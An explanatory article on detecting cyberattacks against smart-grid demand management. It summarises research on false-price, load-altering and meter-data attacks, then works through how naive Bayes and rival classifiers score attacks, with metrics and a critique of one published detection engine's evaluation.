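# Naive Bayes and similar classifiers for detecting attacks on smart-grid demand management: performance and weaknesses

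## Demand-side management and the attacks its detectors look for

Demand-side management (DSM) balances an electricity grid by changing how much electricity customers use and when. It depends on a smart grid, in which meters, household devices and control centres exchange data in both directions, and it needs those data to be accurate. Someone who falsifies a price, a meter reading or a command to an appliance can move demand in the wrong direction. Proposed methods for detecting such attacks include supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to tell normal operation from attack. Naive Bayes is one of the simplest. It applies Bayes' rule as if its input measurements were independent of one another within each class.

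### How price and demand steer each other

A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The grid's frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Utilities traditionally kept the balance by adjusting the output of power stations, so they had to build enough capacity for the few hours of highest demand. *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano, 2016) cites a US Department of Energy figure that a tenth of generating capacity and a quarter of distribution capacity are used less than 5% of the time.

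Demand response is the part of DSM in which customers or their devices react to a price or a request. Under real-time pricing, the customer receives a price that changes at least hourly and adjusts consumption to it. Under direct load control, a company switches the customer's devices on or off.

Take a household with an electric water heater whose controller receives a new price every hour. A tank of hot water stays hot for a while, so the heater can wait. At six in the evening the price is high and the controller leaves the heater off; around midnight the price drops and the tank heats up. The refrigerator and the lights run regardless. Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, describe total demand in just these two parts:

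*d* = *b* + *w*(λ), with *w*(λ) = *D*λ^ε

Here *b* is the price-independent baseline demand, λ is the price, *D* is a scaling constant, and the elasticity ε, between −1 and 0, determines how strongly flexible demand responds to the price. With ε = −0.6, halving the price raises flexible demand by about 50%.

*Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which an intermediary company sends prices or commands to an energy manager for the customer's appliances, and the energy manager controls the heater. The heater's manufacturer has its own connection for monitoring and software updates. Readings travel the other way through the advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), the smart meters and the network linking them to the utility. *Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service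 and Time-Delay Attacks...* (Krohl, Basnet and Zografopoulos, 2026) lists its parts: meters that typically record consumption every 15 to 60 minutes, concentrators that collect readings from many meters, base stations that pass them on, and utility servers that check and process them. The utility uses the readings to forecast the next day's demand and buys electricity for it in advance. If the forecast is too low, the utility buys the rest in the real-time market, usually at a higher price.

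Price and demand therefore form a loop. The grid operator has to announce a price before customers decide how much to use, and it can only estimate their reaction from past demand. In the model of Tan and colleagues, the operator looks at the last period's error *E*, supply minus demand, and corrects the price in proportion:

new price = old price − 2η*E* / (*s*′ − *w*′)

The terms *s*′ and *w*′ are the amounts by which supply and flexible demand change when the price rises by one unit, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the operator corrects the price. If demand exceeded supply, *E* is negative and the price rises. Each round multiplies the remaining error by approximately 1 − 2η, so an η of 0.25 halves the error every period and an η of 0.5 removes it in one. Damping matters even without an attack, because passing wholesale prices directly to customers can make demand oscillate.

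Much of this research concerns future households with many automated devices, but when Giraldo and colleagues wrote, most customers in demand-response programmes were large commercial ones.

Sorting the attacks by the data they affect helps with detection, because a detector cannot flag a change in data it never receives. An attacker can falsify the price on its way to the heater, or take control of the heater without changing the price. An attacker can also alter the consumption figure that the meter sends back, or break into the network that carries the messages, where the intrusion shows up in the traffic before it shows up in any price or reading. Replacing true prices, demand figures or measurements with false ones is usually called false data injection.

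### False prices

If the heater's controller receives a false message at six in the evening that electricity is nearly free, the tank heats at the most expensive hour and the household gets a larger bill. Tan and colleagues point out that an attack on a few meters causes losses for the victims but does not endanger the system. They worried about an attack on many customers at once, because the operator then sets its next price in response to demand that its own prices did not cause.

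They asked when such an attack makes errors grow from round to round instead of dying out. If the attacker multiplies all prices by a constant, the system can become unstable only when that constant is below 1. If the attacker makes meters use out-of-date prices, the system stays stable as long as fewer than half of the consumers are affected. The first result follows from the demand formula, in which multiplying the price by a factor γ multiplies flexible demand by γ^ε. With ε = −0.6 again, halving the price makes that demand about 1.5 times as large and 1.5 times as sensitive to each later price change. An operator whose corrections assume the original, smaller response may overshoot. In a simulated distribution network of 1,405 consumers, attacks of these kinds overloaded lines and transformers. They mention blackouts as a possible further consequence.

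Giraldo and colleagues objected that an attacker who controls the price channel can send any series of prices, not just scaled or delayed ones. Using the same market model, they worked out which distortions the loop amplifies and which it damps. Their attacker is more realistic, but the analysis assumes that the distortions are small compared with the price.

False price information can also cause financial losses for a factory's owner without affecting the grid. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that schedule production around forecast electricity prices. They trained a neural network to forecast German day-ahead prices, used full knowledge of the model to distort its inputs, and let a scheduling program plan production from the corrupted forecasts. When the distortions were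 small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the losses were modest, and demand response kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running the plant at a steady rate. The effect depended on the direction of the distortion as well as its size.

### Manipulated loads and the protections against them

An attacker who controls the water heater can switch it on regardless of the electricity price. Maleki, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, review research on attacks that do this to large numbers of devices at once. They distinguish static attacks, which change the load once or at fixed intervals, from dynamic attacks, which adjust to the grid's response. On the high-voltage transmission grid, researchers expect frequency deviations, overloaded lines and, in the worst case, cascading failures. On local distribution grids, they expect voltage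 to move outside its permitted range. The attacks can also affect electricity markets, because artificial demand moves prices and someone may be in a position to profit.

The severity of an attack depends on the number of devices, the speed of the change in demand, the location and the time of day. Lakshminarayana and colleagues stress speed because the grid has only its inertia, the energy in its spinning generators, to counter a change within one second. Batteries can respond within tens of seconds, and operators can reschedule power stations over several minutes. Wind and solar plants do not naturally supply inertia, so they leave the grid less able to absorb sudden changes.

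No cyberattack is known to have changed demand by even several megawatts, but much larger surges occur for innocent reasons. During England's Euro 2020 match against Germany, British demand jumped by about 1 gigawatt at half-time and 1.6 gigawatts after the final whistle, as viewers put the kettle on. The grid coped, but the operator had expected the surge and had reserves ready, whereas an attack would come without warning.

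The most alarming estimates come from *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), which simulated attacks through internet-connected appliances and concluded that the worst could cause large-scale blackouts. In one simulation, a 30% rise in demand tripped every generator in a simplified model of the western US grid. In another, a 1% rise caused 263 line failures in a model of the Polish grid.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations left out protections that real grids already have. Operators must run the main grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1. Texas, for instance, held at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve against the simultaneous loss of nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 megawatts. If frequency still falls too far, under-frequency load shedding automatically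 disconnects pre-selected blocks of customers, sparing places such as hospitals, before generators start to trip. The earlier model also removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rating, whereas real relays disconnect it only after a delay that depends on the overload.

Huang and colleagues included these protections in a simulation of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. A sudden 1% increase in demand, equivalent to about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz without triggering any of the protections. After a 10% increase, the protections shed 5% of the load and the frequency settled. A 30% increase, or roughly 24 million air conditioners, triggered all three stages of load shedding, and the frequencies of the grid's regions diverged so that the grid would have to run as separate islands. A 30% drop in demand disconnected a quarter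 of generation before the frequency returned to near 60 hertz. None of these cases ended in a system-wide blackout, but customers lost power in some of them, and an islanded grid is less able to withstand another fault.

The argument is convincing against a crude surge spread evenly over the grid, the case simulated in the paper. But it assumes that operators comply with N-1, and the paper mentions past blackouts in which a misconfigured protection device failed to act. It also leaves attacks concentrated in one area to later work. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) argues that an attacker who knows the state of the grid and chooses the time and place can do more damage than one who strikes everywhere at random. In simulations by Maleki and colleagues, dynamic attacks also caused cascading failures with protections in place. The protections therefore raise the scale or skill an attacker needs, by an amount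 that depends on the grid, but all the evidence on either side comes from simulation.

According to *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026), the grid can probably compensate for any harm from delaying a single genuine control signal. To cause serious harm, an attacker would have to delay many signals in a coordinated way.

### False demand reports and intrusions into the meter network

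An attacker can also change what the meter reports without altering the price or the heater. If a household uses four kilowatt-hours and the meter reports one, the customer has stolen three. Krohl and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity theft and data manipulation cost the industry up to $96 billion a year worldwide.

When many meters report less consumption than there is, the operator underestimates demand and announces too low a price, which encourages still more consumption. The utility also buys too little electricity in advance and has to make up the difference in the real-time market. Checking the authenticity of price messages would not detect this attack, because the messages are genuine. Most early work on false data injection dealt with measurements on the main grid, which operators often protect well. Tan and colleagues considered household meters much easier to attack.

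An intrusion into the meter network can be the first step towards any of these attacks, and it can do harm by itself if readings arrive late or not at all. Krohl and colleagues simulated a small network of eight meters, two concentrators and one utility server. Adding a delay of 500 milliseconds to some links raised the average response time from 0.22 to 69.5 milliseconds but caused no additional failed requests. Dropping half the packets on the affected links caused 87 requests to fail, 5.31% of the total. When they disabled one concentrator, readings continued to arrive through the other.

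They then converted the 5.31% into dollars for a region with 10,000 meters and got $1,009 a day in normal conditions and $5,097 a day when prices are high, or 10 to 51 cents per meter per day. These figures look closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The calculation multiplies the share of failed requests by all the energy the meters record and by the full real-time price, which assumes that the utility bought none of the electricity with missing readings in advance. The simulated network also did not resend lost messages within a polling cycle, although many real networks would.

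### What a supervised classifier does

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors traffic or measurements and raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. The simplest kind uses signature rules, which are fixed descriptions of known attacks. For example, a rule might raise an alarm whenever a command to the water heater comes from an address that is not on an approved list. Such rules are easy to understand and need little computing power, but they miss attacks that no rule describes.

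Anomaly detection starts from normal behaviour instead and needs no examples of attacks. Giraldo and colleagues used a change-point detector called CUSUM (cumulative sum). At each step, it adds a measurement's deviation from its predicted value to a running total, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary noise, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, so small deviations that persist count for more than one brief spike. Giraldo and colleagues found the expected trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. They also found that an attack could remain undetected, but that it then had little effect on the grid. The weakness of anomaly detection is that harmless events, such as a heatwave or a football final, can also cause alarms because they make demand depart from the forecast.

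A supervised classifier learns from examples of both normal operation and attack. For the water heater, each example might be one hour. Its features would be the price the controller received, the electricity the heater used, the forecast usage and the time of day, and its label would be "normal" or "attack". The classifier learns how features relate to labels from one set of labelled hours, the training data. Researchers then compare its predictions with the labels on a separate set, the test data.

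Many classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability of attack, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches more attacks but also flags more normal hours. The system's operator has to choose a threshold by weighing the harm from a missed attack against the effort wasted on investigating a false alarm.

Labelled attack data is hard to get in this field. No large load-altering attack is on record, so researchers mostly have to simulate the attacks they train on, and a classifier learns to detect what its designers assume an attack looks like. Maleki and colleagues describe a general weakness of data-driven detection, which is that the training data may not represent real conditions. They also warn of evasion, in which an attacker alters malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as normal. The alternative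 they describe is a detector built on equations for the grid. It needs less data but requires an accurate model, which becomes harder to write as the equipment on the grid grows more varied.

Detectors can also have few features to work with. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that operators of the main grid cannot practically measure every customer's demand in real time. A detector there has to infer an attack from frequency and voltage signals. One neural network did so within 89 milliseconds on a standard 57-node test grid, but few real grids have enough of the fast sensors it relied on.

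### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 hours of the water heater's operation, 50 of them under attack. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 40 (true alarms) | 10 (missed attacks) | 50 |
| Normal | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correctly left alone) | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, which here is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%. A detector that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 95%, because it would be right in all 950 normal hours.

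Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags as attacks, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so an operator who followed up every alarm would find no attack in about seven cases out of ten.

F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

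F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either of them is low. It is 0.43 for the attack class and 0.94 for the normal class, when "normal" is treated as the class to detect. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.69. It counts both classes equally however many cases each contains, so the silent detector scores poorly on it despite its high accuracy. That detector's F1 is 0 for attacks (by convention, because it raises no alarms) and 0.97 for normal hours, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.49.

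Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, precision also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks occurred in one hour out of 10,000 instead of one in 20, a classifier with the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack hour, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

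## How naive Bayes and its rivals turn data into an alarm

Naive Bayes bases each alarm on a score from a formula short enough to work out by hand. Most rival classifiers need more data or more computing power.

### From Bayes' rule to a score

Suppose a detector receives a list of features *x* for one hour of the water heater's operation. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the hour belongs to an attack:

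P(attack | *x*) = P(attack) × P(*x* | attack) / P(*x*)

P(attack) is the class prior, the share of hours under attack before anyone looks at the features. P(*x* | attack) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these features in an attack hour, and P(*x*) is the probability of seeing them in any hour. The same rule holds for normal hours. Dividing one version by the other removes P(*x*):

P(attack | *x*) / P(normal | *x*) = [P(attack) / P(normal)] × [P(*x* | attack) / P(*x* | normal)]

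The odds of an attack after seeing the features are therefore the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio.

The difficulty lies in the likelihoods. If a detector judged whole days by 24 readings, each recording only whether the heater was on or off, those readings could combine in 2²⁴ ways, or nearly 17 million. Nobody has enough labelled days to estimate how often each combination occurs. Naive Bayes assumes instead that the features are independent within each class, so that their probabilities multiply:

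P(*x* | attack) = P(*x*₁ | attack) × P(*x*₂ | attack) × … × P(*xₙ* | attack)

Now 24 probabilities per class are enough. The features are assumed to be independent only within each class, meaning that once we know whether the hour is normal or under attack, one feature gives no further information about another. Two features may still be closely related in the data as a whole, because an attack changes both.

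Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = ln[P(attack) / P(normal)] + Σ ln[P(*xᵢ* | attack) / P(*xᵢ* | normal)]

Each feature raises the score if its value is more common under attack and lowers it if the value is more common in normal operation. Ng and Jordan (2001) write the classifier in this form in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* and set the threshold at zero, where the two classes are equally probable. The probability of attack is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

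Zero is the right threshold only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of attack exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2.

### Where the numbers come from

Training a naive Bayes classifier mostly means counting. According to *Naive Bayes*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, the usual estimate of a class's prior is its relative frequency in the training data. That may be far from its frequency in use. For a feature with a few possible values, such as the type of command a device received, the likelihood of a value is the share of training cases in the class that have it.

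If a value never occurs in one of the classes, its estimated probability for that class is zero, and multiplying by zero cancels the evidence from every other feature. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) uses the standard remedy, the Laplace correction, which adds a small amount to every count.

Prices and loads are numbers on a continuous scale, and the most common choice for them is a Gaussian, or normal, distribution for each feature in each class:

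p(*x* | class) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp[−(*x* − μ)² / (2σ²)]

Here μ is the mean of the feature in that class and σ² is its variance. John and Langley (1995), in *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*, estimate the mean as the average of the training values and the variance as their average squared distance from that mean. A program needs to keep only three running totals: the number of cases, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. In their small example, one class has the values 1, 1.2 and 3. The values sum to 5.2 and their squares to 11.44, which gives a mean of 1.73. The variance is 1.21 if the squared distances are summed and divided by one less than the number of cases, as statisticians often do for small samples.

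The Gaussian is a separate assumption from independence, and household devices can violate it badly. A water heater draws either close to full power or almost nothing, so a Gaussian fitted to its readings can peak in the middle, at a level the heater rarely draws. John and Langley replaced the single Gaussian with an average of many narrow ones, each centred on one training value. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 66.2% on a data set for identifying types of glass, but fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on one for heart disease. The method also has to store every training value and go through all the values for a class to judge a new case. Domingos and Pazzani used a method that needs less memory and computation, dividing each feature's range into ten equal intervals and counting the training values in each. Averaged over 28 data sets, it was 79.1% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the Gaussian version.

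### One reading, worked through

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the gap between a household's actual and forecast consumption, scaled to have a variance of 1 in both normal and attack hours. The mean is 0 in normal hours and 2 in attack hours. One hour in 100 is an attack hour, and the current reading is 3.

A reading of 3 lies three standard deviations from the normal mean but only one from the attack mean. The Gaussian formula gives a density of about 0.0044 for normal operation and 0.242 for attack, so the likelihood ratio is about 54.6. Its natural logarithm is (3² − 1²) / 2 = 4. The prior odds of attack are 1 to 99, with a logarithm of about −4.6. Adding the two logarithms gives a score of about −0.6, which corresponds to odds of about 0.55 to 1, or a 36% probability of attack.

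The reading is more than 50 times as likely under attack as in normal operation, but the hour is still more likely to be normal because normal hours are so much more common. With a 50% threshold, the detector raises no alarm until the reading reaches 3.3. With the 10% threshold from the cost calculation above, it raises an alarm at 3.

In this example, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a reading *x* is 2*x* − 2, which is linear in *x* because the two variances are equal. If the variance under attack were 4 instead of 1, a reading of −3 would be about twice as likely under attack as in normal operation, even though the attack mean is positive. The wider distribution makes extreme readings in both directions suspicious.

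### When the same evidence counts twice

A second feature that always equals the first, perhaps because two sensors measure the same circuit, adds no information, so the probability should stay at 36%. But naive Bayes treats the second reading as independent evidence and multiplies by 54.6 again. The combined ratio is then about 2,981, which raises the odds to 30 to 1 and the probability to about 97%. A third identical feature would raise it to 99.9%.

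Consecutive hourly loads are a milder case of the same problem. The weather, the people at home and the appliances in use change little between six and seven in the evening. If the forecast was too low at six because the evening was colder than expected, it will probably be too low at seven as well. The loads are therefore correlated within the class of normal hours, where naive Bayes assumes they are independent. Readings taken during an attack that lasts several hours are correlated in the same way.

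Even partial correlation can badly distort naive Bayes's estimate of the probability of attack. Suppose two consecutive readings are both 3, with the same means and variances as before and a correlation of 0.8 in each class. If the readings are jointly Gaussian, the correct probability of attack is about 46%. Naive Bayes still gives 97% because its formula ignores the correlation.

This effect is well documented outside the electricity sector. Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, found that naive Bayes' probabilities for texts approach zero or one exponentially as the documents get longer, since additional words do not always add information. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, explain more generally that features tend to be positively correlated, which makes most scores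 too extreme. Several correlated readings that look ordinary also make naive Bayes too confident that an hour is normal, and they can outweigh one feature that correctly points to an attack.

### Why the ranking can stay useful

Naive Bayes nevertheless often classifies well. Domingos and Pazzani start their explanation with the fact that accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, the estimate is far off but the decision is still the best possible.

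They illustrated this with three features, *A*, *B* and *C*, where *B* is a copy of *A* and *C* is independent of both. The two classes are equally common. Let *p* be the probability of the positive class given *A* alone, and *q* the probability given *C* alone. The best possible rule chooses the positive class when

*q* > 1 − *p*

while naive Bayes, which counts *A* twice, chooses it when

*q* > (1 − *p*)² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

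For *p* = 0.6 the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.31, so the two rules disagree only when *q* falls between those values. They disagree on slightly less than a tenth of all possible combinations of *p* and *q*.

Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods on their 28 data sets, most of which contained clearly dependent features. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on 19 of them. The average degree of dependence in a data set explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the two methods.

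Zhang (2004), in *The Optimality of Naive Bayes*, found this explanation superficial. It shows that naive Bayes can classify correctly even when its probabilities are wrong, but not why dependence so rarely pushes them to the wrong side of the threshold. Zhang argues that the effect of dependence is determined by how it is distributed between the classes. Outdoor temperature and hour of the day, for example, are strongly related. If attackers strike at all hours and in all weather, that relation multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor and drops out of their ratio. Dependences can also cancel each other when some exaggerate the evidence for attack and others the evidence for normal operation. The dependence between hourly loads is less likely to be harmless, because the loads share evidence about the attack and naive Bayes counts it again for each load.

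Double counting does more harm when attacks are rare than in the example with equally common classes. When naive Bayes is given the same reading twice in the Gaussian example, it doubles the evidence but not the prior. If half of all hours were attack hours, the log prior odds would be zero, so doubling the evidence would never change a decision. With attacks in 1% of hours, double counting lowers the alarm threshold from a reading of 3.3 to 2.15. Recall rises from 10% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 1.6% and precision falls from about 67% to 22%.

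Double counting does not change the order of the cases. A higher reading still gets a higher score, and a randomly chosen attack hour still outranks a randomly chosen normal hour about 92% of the time. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% would make the double-counting detector raise the same alarms as the correct one. An operator can therefore undo this error by choosing the threshold from results on labelled data instead of trusting the stated probability.

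In *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, Zhang and Su (2004) measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Over 15 standard data sets, naive Bayes averaged 90.4%, compared with 85.3% for a decision-tree program designed for good rankings, although the tree was significantly better on four of them. They also revisited a task on which Domingos and Pazzani had shown naive Bayes to fail, in which a case is positive if at least 8 of 25 yes-or-no features are "yes" and all combinations are equally common. Naive Bayes wrongly classifies cases with six or seven "yes" features as positive, but it ranks every true positive above every negative, so changing the threshold would correct all of its errors.

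Double counting can also change how hours are ranked. Suppose the score counts one reading twice and a second, independent reading once, with the same means and variances as before. An hour with readings of 3 and 0 then gets a higher attack score than an hour with readings of 1 and 2.5, although it should get a lower one. In the same way, features that appear in many correlated versions, such as a long run of hourly loads, can outweigh a single independent feature.

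A good ranking is also not enough when the harm from an error varies from case to case. Zadrozny and Elkan worked with a charity's mailing list, where sending a letter cost 68 cents and was worthwhile only if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeded that amount. A person less likely to donate could still be the better choice if the expected gift was large enough. A utility faces a similar decision if a false alarm at the evening peak causes more disruption than one at 3 a.m.

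They corrected the probabilities by binning. Their program sorts the training cases by score, divides them into ten groups of equal size and replaces each score with the actual share of positive cases in its group. This significantly improved the estimates. But ten groups are too few for a detector of rare attacks. If 1% of cases are attacks, only a tenth of the cases in the top group would be attacks, even with a perfect ranking. Another common correction fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, found that naive Bayes scores are often so skewed that this curve can make the probabilities worse.

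### How the rivals draw their boundaries

Every classifier with a threshold divides the possible cases into two regions, and classifiers differ most visibly in the boundary between those regions. With two features, each case is a point on a plane. The boundary for Gaussian naive Bayes is a straight line if each feature has the same variance in both classes, and a curve otherwise.

**Logistic regression** also draws a straight line. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score). During training, naive Bayes estimates the distribution of each feature separately, whereas logistic regression adjusts all its weights together until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If one feature is a copy of another, training splits the weight between them, so the evidence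 counts only once. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* compares both methods on a data set with two redundant features. Logistic regression gave accurate probabilities, while Gaussian naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1.

A straight-line boundary fails when the meaning of one feature depends on another. In normal operation, the water heater runs when electricity is cheap and stays off when it is expensive. If an attacker who controls the heater does the reverse, and cheap and expensive hours are equally common in both classes (normal and attack), then the heater is on half the time and the price is high half the time in both. Neither feature alone helps to detect the attack, so naive Bayes cannot separate the classes at all, and no straight line can either. The designer could solve this by adding a combined feature, such as the difference between actual consumption and the consumption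 expected at the current price.

A **decision tree** can represent the combination without such help by splitting the cases by price and then splitting each group by whether the heater is on. *A Performance Comparison of Data Mining Algorithms Based Intrusion Detection System* (El Mrabet, El Ghazi and Kaabouch, 2020) describes how C4.5 chooses its splits. At each step it looks for the feature that best separates attack from normal cases, measured by the fall in entropy. Entropy is 1 bit for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a pure one. C4.5 divides the fall by the information in the split itself, to avoid favouring splits into many tiny groups. The resulting boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes. A large tree can fit chance patterns in the training data, and a small one gives the same score to many different cases.

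A **random forest** reduces the first of these problems by growing many trees and combining their votes. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the cases, and each split considers only a random selection of the features, so the trees make different mistakes. Their combined boundary still has steps, but smaller ones. **Gradient boosting** also combines trees but builds them one after another. Each new tree, usually a small one, fits the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. The result can be very accurate, but training has to stop before the trees begin to fit noise.

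A **support vector machine** finds the line that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Only the training cases at the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine where the line runs. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, lets the boundary curve. The output is a case's position relative to the boundary, not a probability.

A **neural network** passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on labelled cases. With enough units, the boundary can take almost any shape, which makes neural networks suitable for raw series of measurements from which no one has picked out useful features.

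The methods also differ in how their probabilities go wrong. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that boosted trees push probabilities away from 0 and 1, the opposite of naive Bayes, while neural networks had neither bias. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities. A 50% threshold therefore means different things for different classifiers, so comparing them only at that threshold can mislead.

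### Data, computing power and the appeal of a cheap model

Naive Bayes needs few examples because it estimates each feature separately. Ng and Jordan compared how its error and that of logistic regression fall as training data increases. With enough data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, but the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Under certain conditions, the number naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 20 features to 40 would then double the number of examples needed for logistic regression but raise it by only about a quarter for naive Bayes.

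In Ng and Jordan's experiments on 15 data sets, naive Bayes was typically better with little data and logistic regression caught up as the data grew, except on some small data sets. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, questioned whether these two regimes are as distinct as Ng and Jordan claimed. In detecting attacks on demand management, the advantage of naive Bayes depends on where the attack data come from. Real attacks are scarce, which makes a method that needs few examples attractive. Researchers who simulate attacks can produce as many examples as they like, and for them this advantage largely disappears.

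The cost of judging a new case varies more widely:

| Classifier | Boundary | Work for one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Straight or smoothly curved | A short calculation per feature |
| Logistic regression | Straight | One multiplication per feature |
| Decision tree | Steps | A few comparisons |
| Random forest, gradient boosting | Many small steps | A few comparisons in each of up to hundreds of trees |
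| Support vector machine | Straight, or curved with a kernel | One multiplication per feature or, with a kernel, a comparison with every support vector |
| Neural network | Almost any shape | One multiplication per weight, often thousands or more |

When El Mrabet and colleagues timed four of these methods on network traffic records, naive Bayes was the fastest, followed by the decision tree, the support vector machine and the random forest.

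Manufacturers build meters and home gateways, the small computers that connect household devices to the network, cheaply and in large numbers, so cost matters. Checking data inside the home lets the device react even if the link to the utility is slow or compromised, and detailed consumption data need not leave the house. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier with 20 features and two classes consists of 81 numbers: a mean and a variance for each feature in each class, and one prior. It can update its running totals with each new reading and then discard the reading, so it needs no archive of the household's behaviour.

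These advantages are easy to overstate. Logistic regression with 20 features needs only 21 numbers and takes no more computation to run than naive Bayes. A small neural network with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,600 weights, or roughly 22 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. The utility can train any of these models on a large computer and send only the result to the home. A meter that records consumption every 15 minutes has 15 minutes to classify each reading. Speed is a serious constraint mainly for devices that inspect every message on a network or must react to the grid's frequency within a fraction of a second.

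A device that updates its classifier in the home keeps separate running totals for normal hours and hours under attack. It has to know which kind an hour was before it can add the reading to the right totals, and a household has nobody to supply that label.

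## A demand-management engine with a naive Bayes security agent

*Secure and resilient demand side management engine using machine learning* (Babar, Tariq and Jan, 2020) proposes an engine that receives messages from household networks, uses naive Bayes to judge whether the communication is secure, and decides which appliances may run. The paper reports that the classifier recognised 93% of insecure cases. This result is weak evidence that the classifier can detect attacks on demand management, because the data described web services and the labels probably came from a formula applied to the classifier's own features.

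### How the engine works

Each home appliance has a ZigBee sensor, a low-power radio with its own identification number, and a management station sends the commands that switch appliances off. The home network connects to the engine, which takes into account the price, the supplier's load limit and each device's priority. A device with "real time" priority runs regardless of cost and load, while a low-priority device can be shut down to make room for others. A water heater would normally have low priority, but an attacker who got the engine to accept a message giving the heater real-time priority could make it run at the evening peak.

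Babar and colleagues use a "resilient agent" with three parts to stop such messages. The provider manager keeps a profile of each electricity provider, including its identity, abilities and trust level. The consumer manager does the same for consumers. The monitoring analyst watches the communication between them and classifies it with naive Bayes. Babar and colleagues chose this method because it performs better than others when the features are independent, but they did not report checking whether theirs were.

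They also leave it unclear what the analyst judges. In some passages it classifies communication as secure or insecure, and in others it identifies dishonest participants. If a provider with a long honest record sends a single false price after a break-in, a judgement based on that record would probably miss it.

### The security score

The engine expresses security as a score *S*, the plain average of the feature values:

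*S* = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *Fₙ*) / *n*

The score falls into one of five classes:

| Score | Class |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fully secure |
| 0.76 to below 1 | Good secure |
| 0.51 to below 0.76 | Fairly secure |
| 0.26 to below 0.51 | Partially insecure |
| 0 to below 0.26 | Fully insecure |

Suppose a device has four features with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 (invented for illustration). Their average gives a score of 0.70, so the device is "fairly secure". For their evaluation, Babar and colleagues merged the five classes into two and counted every score of at least 0.51 as secure.

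If the last feature dropped from 0.4 to 0, the score would still be 0.60 and the device would still count as secure. An average gives every feature the same weight, so three good values can offset one that clearly points to an attack. Naive Bayes could learn to give that feature more weight, but only if the training labels mark such cases as attacks.

### What the evaluation measured

Babar and colleagues trained the classifier on a table in which 340 consumers assess 900 services. The source they cite is WS-DREAM, a public repository of quality measurements, system logs and user reviews for research on web services. One of its data sets records the response time and throughput that 339 users experienced with 5,825 web services. It includes no electricity prices, commands to appliances or labelled attacks on a grid.

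The results, as shares of each true class, were:

| | Classified as secure | Classified as insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 94% | 6% |
| Insecure | 7% | 93% |

If "insecure" means "attack", recall is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 6%.

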